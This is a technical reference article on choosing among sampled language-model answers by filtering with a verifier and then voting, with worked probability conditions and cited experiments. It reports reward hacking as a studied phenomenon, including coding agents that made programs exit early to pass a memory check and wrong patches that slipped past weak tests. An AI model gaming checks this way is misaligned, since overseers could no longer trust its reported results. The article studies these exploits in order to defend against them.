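# Voting among high-scoring candidates as a defence against verifier exploitation

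## Candidates, verifiers, votes and exploits

Filter-then-vote is a method for choosing one answer from the many responses that a language model can write for the same problem. An automatic checker, the verifier, scores every response. The method keeps the high-scoring responses and returns the answer that most of them reach. It is meant to limit the damage from the verifier's mistakes. If a system just returns the highest-scoring response, a single wrong response that the verifier overrates can spoil the result. Filter-then-vote is a form of test-time scaling, which means using extra computation while a model works on a problem rather than during training.

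### Sampling many candidates

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random, so two runs on the same problem usually give different responses. Each response, including its final answer, is a candidate, and the model that writes the candidates is the generator. For a mathematics problem, a candidate is a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer such as a number. For a programming task, it is a program or a patch that changes existing code.

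Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is correct. If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, N attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which researchers call coverage. Over a whole benchmark, coverage grows more slowly than the average success rate would suggest, because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*) analysed 10,000 published samples for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's success rate, averaged across the problems, is 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. It is actually 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

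A system can generate a correct candidate and still return a wrong answer. In the same data, coverage eventually reaches 98%, but the most common answer is correct on only about 43% of the problems. Choosing by frequency therefore fails on more than half of the problems for which a correct candidate exists.

### Verifiers and why they err

A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidates without access to the right answer. A reward model is a neural network trained to score the quality of a response. A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade candidates. A test suite runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, but it contains no information about other inputs.

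If a verifier gives scores, a threshold turns them into acceptance or rejection. The acceptance rate is the chance that the verifier keeps a candidate, written a for correct candidates and b for candidates with a given wrong answer. A perfect verifier would have a = 1 and b = 0. Iyengar computed overall rates for a pool of eight model judges on MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct candidates and 51% of the wrong ones. The mistakes cluster on particular candidates, with a third of the 11,015 wrong ones getting past at least six of the eight judges.

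Judges and reward models base their scores on the text of a response, and a wrong solution can read much like a right one. The scores may also differ very little between candidates. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) plots one model judge's scores for 180 recorded attempts at command-line tasks, and 139 of the scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55. When scores are that close, small, incidental differences in wording may decide which candidate ranks first.

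Test suites miss errors because nobody can test every input. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from real Python projects, and it uses the tests that developers wrote to check their own fixes. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, distinguish coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, from semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code without checking the property that matters. Their stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. That count depends on the quality of the new tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team first had to revise or remove tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests demanded the behaviour of one particular reference solution.

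Such overly strict tests reject correct candidates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The auditors found that some tests reject working solutions and others pass incomplete ones. They estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, including those with unclear descriptions.

A verifier's acceptance rates also depend on the generator, so anyone who changes the generator has to measure them again. Iyengar found that the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

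### Best-of-N, majority vote and filter-then-vote

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a verifier: sample N candidates, score each one, and return the candidate with the highest score. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this succeeds when the highest-scoring correct candidate scores above every wrong one. The paper gives the example of a mathematics question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, that a small model got right in 30% of single attempts. Best-of-N with a reward model stayed below 80% accuracy on that question even for large N. Adding candidates can even lower accuracy, because each new one may be a wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly.

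A majority vote ignores scores. The software extracts each candidate's final answer, puts candidates with the same answer into one answer group, and returns the largest group's answer, even if that group holds no more than half of the votes. If five candidates end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the vote returns 12. The vote margin is the number of votes for the largest group minus the number for the second largest, which is two in this example.

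Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and self-consistency is still the usual term when one model supplies all the votes. The standard practice had been greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so yields a single response. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree in their final answer more often than wrong ones do. Voting over 40 samples per problem, with no trained verifier, raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Stronger models have since gained less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports improvements that level off early and in some configurations reverse at high sample counts.

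Whether the hypothesis holds on a problem depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The collision index measures this as the chance that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same answer. Suppose 40% of the samples are correct and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers. The index is 1/6, each wrong answer has 10% of the samples, and the correct answer wins any large vote. If the 60% all give one wrong answer, the index is 1 and the correct answer loses. More samples then only reinforce the wrong result, an effect that *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents on hard science questions.

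Filter-then-vote scores N candidates with the verifier, keeps either those above a threshold or a fixed number from the top, and takes a majority vote among them. Cobbe and colleagues let the top-ranked solutions vote on GSM8K in 2021, slightly before the name self-consistency appeared. *CoSPlay* (2026) applies the method to programs. It keeps every program that ties for passing the most tests, runs these programs on fresh random inputs, groups those with matching outputs, and takes its result from the leading group.

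### Tasks that allow a vote

A vote needs answers that software can compare. Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, though they thought it could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two responses agree. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) names multiple-choice options and integers as suitable formats and rules out free-form code and coding agents' edits.

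For many programs that is too strict, because two programs with entirely different text can behave identically. Running both on the same inputs gives evidence of whether they do. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs every candidate on every input and picks the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others. This vote needs inputs but no expected outputs, whereas rejecting programs by their test results needs both, as Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) explain in a comparison of methods in *Test-Time Self-Play*. Essays and large changes to a codebase remain difficult, because they often have neither a short final answer nor an obvious common set of inputs.

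### Ordinary errors and exploits

A blind spot is a kind of wrong candidate that the verifier scores highly. An exploit is a wrong candidate that falls in a blind spot, and any other wrong candidate is an ordinary error.

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The verifier is a model judge that checks every division but not whether the method counts some numbers twice. A candidate that finds 7 multiples of both gets 46. The judge will normally reject it, so it is an ordinary error. A candidate that does not subtract the overlap gets 33 + 20 = 53. The judge gives it full marks because every division is correct, which makes it an exploit.

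*Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes reward hacking as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. One task in the benchmark is to write a program that computes the layout of web pages. A program that always outputs "display: block" gives the correct value for most page elements, so a checker that gave credit for each correct value would reward it. The benchmark therefore gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct.

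An exploit can also be accidental. In one SWE-bench Verified task that Yu and colleagues examined, a correct patch must convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The cause of an exploit makes no difference at the selection step, because accidental exploits receive the same score as those encouraged by training.

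The exploit frequency, e, is the share of all samples on a problem that are exploits. It can be very low. In the coding-agent experiments of *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a judge labelled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts (0.7%) as reward hacking. In three of these, the agent made a program exit early to skip the code that crashed, and the memory check did not catch it. The 17 include only shortcuts that looked deliberate. Yu and colleagues' figure of nearly one in five passing patches is a better guide if accidental exploits also count. Both figures are shares of passing attempts, so the shares of all attempts are lower.

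### Shared and scattered exploits

Suppose ten candidates for the counting problem survive the filter, four correct and six exploits. If all six exploits fail to account for the overlap, they all give 53, which beats the correct answer, 47, by six votes to four. These are shared exploits, meaning that they recur across candidates and lead to the same answer, so their votes add up. The 25 patches without the password conversion are a real example, since they omit the same step and fail on the same inputs.

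Suppose instead that the judge awards full marks to any response that ends by claiming to have checked the result against a complete list of the numbers. A response can make this claim falsely after any answer, so the six exploits might end in 44, 45, 45, 49, 51 and 54. Their votes are then split, and 47 wins with four votes to two for 45. With either blind spot, best-of-N would return a wrong answer if one of the exploits had the top score.

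The defence depends on this difference. Under best-of-N, a wrong answer wins if the verifier scores just one candidate with that answer above all the correct ones. Under filter-then-vote, the generator must give the same wrong answer, and the verifier must accept it, often enough for it to get more votes than the correct answer. A frequent wrong answer loses most of its votes at the filter if the verifier usually rejects it, and one that the verifier always accepts still gets few votes if the generator seldom gives it.

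### A running example

The following problem is invented, and its numbers are round to keep the later calculations simple. Each share is a fraction of all the samples the generator draws on this problem.

| Kind of candidate | Share of samples | Chance that the verifier accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 90% |
| Ordinary error | 69.5% in total, with no single wrong answer above 10% | 10% |
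| Exploit | 0.5% | 100%, always with the top score |

In the notation above, a = 0.9 and e = 0.005, and b is 0.1 for an ordinary wrong answer and 1 for an exploit. "Top score" means that any exploit outranks every non-exploit candidate. The number of samples is unspecified, as is whether the exploits agree on an answer.

The 90% pass rate for correct candidates is close to the 93% that Iyengar measured for model judges on MATH-500. The 10% pass rate for ordinary errors is far lower than the 51% of wrong candidates that those judges accepted, but within the 1.5% to 31% range for the HumanEval tests. The exploit frequency of 0.5% is of the same order as the rate of reward hacking among passing attempts in the coding-agent experiments.

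## Why the highest-scoring candidate gets worse as samples are added

Each extra sample in best-of-N is another chance to find a correct answer and another chance to draw a wrong answer that exploits the verifier. Once the N candidates almost certainly include a correct answer, more samples add almost no benefit but keep raising the risk of an exploit.

### The chance that the pool contains an exploit

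If exploits make up a share e of all samples, a single sample avoids them with probability 1 − e, and N independent samples all avoid them with probability (1 − e)^N. The pool therefore contains at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − e)^N.

In the running example, each sample has a probability e = 0.005 of being an exploit, so the chance that at least one sample is an exploit first exceeds one half at 139 samples. An exploit always gets the top score in this example, so best-of-N fails whenever one is present.

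The accuracy of best-of-N also depends on how the verifier ranks the remaining candidates. In the most favourable case, it scores every correct candidate above every ordinary error. Best-of-N then succeeds if the pool has at least one correct candidate and no exploit, which happens with probability 0.995^N − 0.695^N. The first term is the chance of drawing no exploit, and the second is the chance of drawing only ordinary errors.

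| Samples (N) | Chance of at least one exploit | Best-of-N accuracy, most favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 92.5% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Accuracy peaks at 12 samples and then falls sharply, even though the generator writes 60 correct candidates for every exploit. Real verifiers can produce the same rise and fall, though it is usually less extreme. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K peak at 400 completions.

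The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average e for a whole benchmark can be misleading. Suppose half of the problems have no exploits and the other half have an exploit frequency of 1%. The average is again 0.5%, for which the formula gives 99.3% at N = 1,000, but only about half of the pools actually contain an exploit.

### Competition between the top scores

In practice, exploits do not always outrank every correct candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a more general account. If the generator is correct with probability p, a pool of N candidates has about Np correct ones and N(1 − p) wrong ones. The top score in each group tends to rise as the pool grows, so whether best-of-N succeeds at large N depends on which group's top score rises faster.

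Let p be the probability that a single sample is correct, and let q be the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both candidates are correct, with probability p², or if exactly one is correct and it has the higher score, with probability 2p(1 − p)q. Adding the second sample therefore changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive only when q is above one half.

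At large N, the outcome depends on the rare, very high scores in the upper tails of the two score distributions, and typical scores no longer matter. The starting direction and the tails together give four patterns.

| Does a random correct candidate usually outscore a random wrong one? | Which candidates have the highest scores at large N? | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises throughout |
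| No | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong | Falls throughout |

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already derived the same four patterns by a different route. They proved that, under conditions that cover best-of-N, the expected true quality has at most one peak or one trough as N changes. A rise followed by a fall is the most misleading pattern for someone testing a system, because a trial with a small N shows only the rise.

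### When the decline begins

Yano and colleagues work out this pattern for scores that follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct candidates, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. Accuracy rises and then falls if the correct candidates have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) and the wrong ones have the wider spread (σ_w > σ_c).

The reason is that the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). The mean contributes a fixed amount, while the spread is multiplied by a factor that keeps growing: about 2.1 at N = 10, 3.0 at N = 100 and 3.7 at N = 1,000. Setting the top scores of the two groups equal and solving for N gives the turnover point:

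n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.16) = 3.125, so n* is about 23. Reducing the spread gap to 0.3 raises n* to about 260, and reducing it to 0.2 raises n* to about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore change the recommendation from stopping now to sampling indefinitely.

The formula is also approximate. It gives roughly the number of samples at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks, and it ignores the difference in size between the two groups. In simulations with normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues found that n* was close to the best N.

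They then used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. On GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the RAMO reward model gave correct solutions a mean score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and wrong ones a mean of −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. These figures imply a turnover at about 22 samples, although the number will differ from problem to problem. When a Skywork reward model scored the same generator's MATH solutions, the variance was higher for correct solutions (35) than for wrong ones (22), so the theory predicts no eventual decline.

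About 71% of the problem instances met the condition for a rise followed by a fall, but overall accuracy often kept improving up to the largest pools. With another Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192, while accuracy on the subset of problems with reward hacking fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The two findings are compatible because the condition concerns eventual behaviour, and the fall may begin only in pools larger than anyone would sample. Gains on some problems can also hide losses on others, so a rising benchmark average does not show that a large N is safe for each problem.

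Real scores only roughly follow a normal distribution. For RAMO's scores of correct MATH solutions by Pythia-12B, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 47% of cases, and a skewed version passed in 74%. So the formula is more useful for explaining a decline than for setting N precisely.

### Tests that only accept or reject

A test suite that only passes or fails programs cannot rank the ones that pass. A system that uses such tests typically samples until a program passes, and allowing more attempts can then raise accuracy only up to a limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) attributed this limit to false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the tests. On a given problem, every accepted program has the same chance of being a false positive, no matter how many samples are drawn.

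If the verifier in the running example only accepts or rejects, 27% of all samples are correct and accepted, 6.95% are ordinary errors that are accepted, and 0.5% are exploits. The first accepted candidate is therefore correct 78% of the time, however many attempts the system allows.

Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge correctness. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

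This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the HumanEval tests accept far more of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna-7B's, because that finding concerns the share of wrong programs that pass, not the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. If all correct programs pass, 22% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger fraction of them.

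Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a false positive does harm, for example by introducing a subtle bug. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts. The share of false positives across the benchmark rose with the number of attempts because easy problems produce a passing program early, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where false positives are more common. These models and benchmarks are now old, but the ceiling follows from the acceptance rates and applies to any generator.

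### How much a small average error can cost

A reward model can be accurate on typical responses and still lead best-of-N to select a poor one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the loss in quality as regret, which is how far the selected response's expected true quality falls short of what a good comparison policy would achieve. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error over the generator's ordinary samples, worst-case regret grows in proportion to ε√N.

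A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on one response in every N. Its error on those responses can be as large as ε√N while its mean squared error is only (1/N) × (ε√N)² = ε². For large N, a pool of N candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one such response. With rewards between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.05 and 100 samples, the reward model could overrate the selected response by 0.5. Best-of-N tends to select these overrated responses, even though the error is small when averaged over typical samples.

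The upper bound on regret has another term that shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The best N balances the two terms. Finding it requires knowing the reward model's error and how often the generator writes good responses, and both can vary by problem.

The worst case need not occur in practice, because a better verifier can keep even a very large pool useful. In experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, best-of-N with 8,192 samples reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unaided generator when OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, chose the answer. Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% when the reward model was ARMO-RM, which has 7 billion parameters.

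### Evidence from robot control

The same problem arises when candidates are physical actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A simulator served as the verifier, predicting the result of each sequence and scoring it for safety and progress. A simulated robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence. The team added errors to the verifier's predictions but left the robot's environment unchanged.

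In some groups of tasks, safe completion fell as the number of candidates (N) increased. When the verifier's simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe completion in one group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. In a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, safe completion fell from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50, then partly recovered at N = 75. The team chose these groups because they show the effect clearly. Each percentage comes from 50 episodes, so the drop from 82% to 70% is six episodes.

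The result is more favourable when pooled over all 60 cases and three types of verifier error. Going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect verifier raised it to 49.8%, so the errors removed nearly half of the possible gain. The errors had a larger effect on violations, which fell from 10.3% to only 9.1%, compared with 4.5% under a perfect verifier.

Khattar and colleagues also counted unsafe actions that the verifier had predicted to be safe. In one test, the selection rule discarded every action with a predicted violation and chose the remaining action with the highest task score. With noise in the predicted object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action still rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions could not have removed these actions, because the verifier had predicted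 no violations for them.

### The case for a well-chosen N

Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge it by win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than a fresh sample from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two responses, which is closer to how developers usually train reward models. On these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that can only sample and score.

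Their result differs from that of Huang and colleagues partly because it is about win rate rather than expected reward. Expected reward can depend heavily on rare responses with very high true quality, while win rate depends only on which response is better. The two results largely agree when answers are simply right or wrong. Win rate and expected accuracy are then equivalent up to a constant factor, and Huang and colleagues also expect a well-tuned best-of-N to be nearly optimal.

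Neither paper shows that a large N is safe. Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-N remains vulnerable to reward hacking, and their bound on its loss includes a term that grows in proportion to N. The running example fits their argument, since best-of-12 does very well and best-of-1,000 almost always fails. In practice, it is hard to know that 12 is the right number, because the exploit frequency is normally unknown and varies between problems.

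### Remedies that do not use a vote

Some remedies are votes, such as resampling best-of-N to find its most common output. Others still select by score but limit the influence of the highest scores. The remedies differ mainly in the information they need.

**Stopping early.** Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only the scores of the candidates sampled so far. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes that the group with the higher mean is correct, and estimates n*. Sampling stops once there are at least 32 samples, the pool has reached n*, and the lower-scoring group has the wider spread. The assumption about the means was wrong for 11% of the problem instances. With one reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 32% of the samples and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from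 5.7% to 11.6%, but best-of-N with just 32 samples reached 19.0% on the same problems.

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, needs a calibration set in which each response has both a verifier score and a true score. It uses this set to find the number of samples, N, at which expected true quality stops rising. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws a candidate at random but favours higher scorers, so the result depends less on one overrated candidate. In the robot study, soft selection raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% for the arm that responded too strongly, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with noisy object positions. No single setting worked best for every type of error.

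Huang and colleagues regularise the selection by limiting how strongly the system may favour a response relative to how often the generator writes it. Their algorithm accepts each candidate with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds a cutoff. For a fixed strength of regularisation, the algorithm's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. But users have to tune the strength, because the best value depends on the reward model's error and the generator's coverage of good responses. In the Phi-3-Mini experiments, the tuned algorithm turned the 5.6% loss with OASST into a 0.9% gain. With the better ARMO-RM, it gained 12.4%, about the same as best-of-N.

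In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract an uncertainty penalty from each response's score, penalising unfamiliar responses more. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the generator. A large prediction error suggests that a response differs from the ordinary ones, so its score may be unreliable. The method needs prompts, sampled responses and access to the reward model's internals, but no correct answers. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N with OASST peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The method is best suited to exploits that look unusual. An exploit that reads like an ordinary solution, such as the answer 53 in the counting problem, may receive little or no penalty.

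Sriraman and Block suggest keeping the top 1/M of the candidates by score and returning one of them at random. Adding samples then does not weaken the guarantee, but someone still has to choose M. In the running example with a large pool, exploits are 0.5% of all samples and always rank first. If the system keeps the top 10%, about 5% of the kept candidates are exploits, so it returns one about 5% of the time. Keeping only the top 1% raises this to about 50%. The method needs no labels once M is set, but it ignores whether the kept candidates agree on an answer.

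## Keeping the high scorers and letting them vote

Taking a vote among the high scorers, instead of returning one of them at random, cuts the risk of returning an exploit to almost nothing, as long as many more of them give the correct answer than the exploit's answer.

### The procedure

Filter-then-vote has five steps:

1. Sample N candidates from the generator.
2. Score every candidate with the verifier.
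3. Keep the candidates whose scores reach a threshold, or keep the k highest scorers.
4. Put the kept candidates that give the same answer into one answer group.
5. Count the candidates in each group and return the answer of the largest group.

This procedure is the same as best-of-N when it keeps one candidate and the same as a plain majority vote when it keeps all N.

A threshold keeps every candidate that scores above it, so the number of voters varies by problem and can be zero. A top-k rule always keeps k candidates, however bad they are. It needs only a ranking, so it suits reward models whose scores have no fixed meaning.

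The vote can end in a tie. In a baseline that let programs vote, Yoshiyama and colleagues kept every program that tied for the highest count, but a system that must return a single program needs a rule for breaking ties.

The method also needs a rule for when the verifier rejects every candidate. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026), a study of voting with a fixed number of model calls, falls back on a plain vote among all the candidates.

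A threshold has a practical advantage over a top-k rule because the system can count votes as the samples arrive. Sampling can stop once the leading answer is too far ahead for the remaining calls to change the result. Li and Li prove that stopping at this point always gives the same answer as making all the calls. When they replayed stored runs of 16 calls without a filter, stopping early saved 28% to 30% of the calls. With a filter, calls that produce rejected candidates still count towards the limit. The proof assumes that later samples leave earlier votes in place. A top-k rule breaks that assumption because a new high scorer can push an earlier voter out.

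### An early use on grade-school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) proposed a vote among the top-ranked solutions as an improvement on best-of-N. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 models to solve problems from GSM8K, a benchmark the paper introduced. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict the label. A solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct, so the verifier's training data contained some mistakes.

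With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, best-of-N got worse beyond 400 completions. The team suggested that a larger search eventually runs into "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and inferred that the verifier might often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. Such heuristics would probably leave it with blind spots.

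Letting several top-ranked solutions vote raised accuracy further. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200, so as a share of the samples it fell from 3–5% to about 0.9%.

These numbers come from one old verifier on one set of easy problems and do not carry over directly to other systems. A builder needs to know how the right number of voters depends on the verifier's errors. The conditions derived below come from elementary probability and are original to this reference.

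### The condition for a score threshold

Suppose that a share p of all samples is correct and that the verifier accepts a correct sample with probability a. Each new sample then adds a vote for the correct answer with probability p × a. For a particular wrong answer w, with share p_w and acceptance rate b_w, the probability is p_w × b_w. After N independent samples, the expected numbers of votes are N × p × a and N × p_w × b_w. As N grows, random variation becomes small compared with the gap between them. With many samples, the correct answer therefore wins exactly when

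p × a > p_w × b_w for every wrong answer w.

The running example meets this condition easily, even if all the exploits give the same answer.

| Answer | Share × acceptance rate | Expected votes at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 270 |
| Largest ordinary error | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 | 5 |

Best-of-1,000 almost always fails on this problem. In the vote, an exploit counts for no more than any other accepted candidate, though weighting votes by score would restore part of the exploit's advantage. A shared exploit that the verifier always accepts would have to make up more than 27% of all samples to win the vote.

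Filtering can also lead the vote to the correct answer when a plain vote would get it wrong. Suppose 20% of the samples are correct, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the acceptance rates are again 0.9 for correct samples and 0.1 for wrong ones. Among 1,000 samples, the wrong answer wins the plain vote by 300 to 200. After filtering, the correct answer wins by 180 to 30.

Rearranging the condition shows that the verifier is good enough when b_w/a is smaller than p/p_w. Iyengar's model judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the correct answer would win if it were a little more than half as common as the leading wrong answer. But 51% is an average over many wrong answers, and the rate for the leading wrong answer on a particular problem may be much higher. The condition has to hold separately for each problem, so average acceptance rates cannot show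 that it does.

How many samples count as "many" depends on the gap between the products. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that a given wrong answer ties with or beats the correct one to at most

(1 − (√(p × a) − √(p_w × b_w))²)^N.

For the largest ordinary error in the running example, this is 14% at N = 10, 0.3% at N = 30 and less than one in a hundred million at N = 100. A close contest needs far more samples. If the products were 0.20 and 0.18, the answer with the higher product would need about 2,600 samples to win 95% of the time.

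### How many candidates to keep

A top-k rule can fail on a problem where a threshold succeeds, because exploits with the highest scores take the top places. In the worst case, every exploit gives the same answer and outranks every other candidate. A pool of N candidates contains about N × e exploits. If k is no larger than that, all the voters are exploits.

If k is larger, k − N × e places remain. Let c be the fraction of these remaining voters that are correct. The correct answer gets c × (k − N × e) votes and the exploit gets N × e, so the correct answer comes out ahead of the exploit when

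k/N > e × (1 + 1/c).

Since c cannot exceed 1, the right-hand side is at least 2e. Even with a verifier that makes no other mistakes, the share of candidates the system keeps must be more than twice the exploit frequency.

In the running example, 1,000 samples contain about five exploits.

| Candidates kept (k) | Exploits | Other voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | The exploit wins |
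| 10 | 5 | 5 | A tie at best |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | The correct answer beats the exploit if at least 6 of the 25 are correct |

In this example, about 80% of the other candidates the verifier accepts are correct. If the same is true of the 25, the correct answer gets about 20 votes.

A k that only just meets the condition is risky, because the number of exploits varies from pool to pool. If all the other voters are correct, k = 12 is enough to outvote five exploits. But 38% of pools contain six or more, and then the correct answer can at best tie. With k = 30, the correct answer fails to win only when a pool contains at least 15 exploits, as about 0.02% of pools do.

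The number kept also has to grow in proportion to the pool. If N rises to 10,000 and k stays at 30, the pool contains about 50 exploits, which fill all 30 places. Keeping too many candidates is also risky, because lower scorers enter and c falls. In the rescue example above, keeping all 1,000 candidates is the same as a plain vote, which the wrong answer wins.

When Cobbe and colleagues drew 3,200 samples, voting worked best with the top 30, or 0.94%. The condition means that this vote could withstand a shared, top-ranked exploit only if the exploit made up less than about 0.47% of all samples, or about 0.31% if half of the other voters were wrong. The 0.5% exploit in the running example would take about 16 of the 30 places and win the vote. These limits don't show how common exploits were in the data Cobbe and colleagues used. They chose the number of voters for its average accuracy, which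 can be high even if the vote loses on a few problems with frequent exploits.

Their smaller voting groups make sense for a pool of 100. If 0.5% of candidates are exploits, the pool contains at least one exploit 39.4% of the time, at least two 9.0% of the time, and at least three 1.4% of the time. If the other top candidates are all correct, these are the failure rates of best-of-100, a vote among the top three, and a vote among the top five, respectively. A vote among a few candidates removes most of the risk because a small pool rarely contains several exploits.

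### Scattered exploits

The calculations so far assume that the exploits all give the same answer. If every exploit gives a different answer, each of those answers has one vote, so the correct answer needs only two and the requirement falls to k > N × e + 1/c. In the running example with c = 1, keeping seven candidates is then enough, compared with 11 when the exploits agree. The difference is larger when the verifier is poor at ranking the other candidates. With c = 0.2, keeping 11 is enough if the exploits differ, compared with 31 if they agree. Differences between exploits don't help if exploits fill all the places, because then no correct candidate has a vote.

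Li and Li calculated how much the scattering of wrong answers affects the accuracy of a plain vote over 16 calls. In every case, each call has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer, a 60% chance of giving a wrong one and a 10% chance of giving no valid answer. The correct answer loses any tie. If all the wrong responses agree, the vote is right 7.4% of the time. Accuracy rises to 27.7% with two equally likely wrong answers, 71.9% with eight and 88.7% with 32.

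### A softer cutoff

Rakhsha and colleagues replace the fixed k with repeated resampling, in a method called Majority-of-the-Bests. The method draws m of the N scored candidates at random, with replacement, and records the answer of the highest scorer among them. It repeats this many times (10,000 is usually enough) and returns the most frequently recorded answer. This needs no further model calls. Candidates near the top of the ranking are most often the highest scorers in their subsets, so the method works much like a top-k vote with a gradual cutoff and roughly N/m voters.

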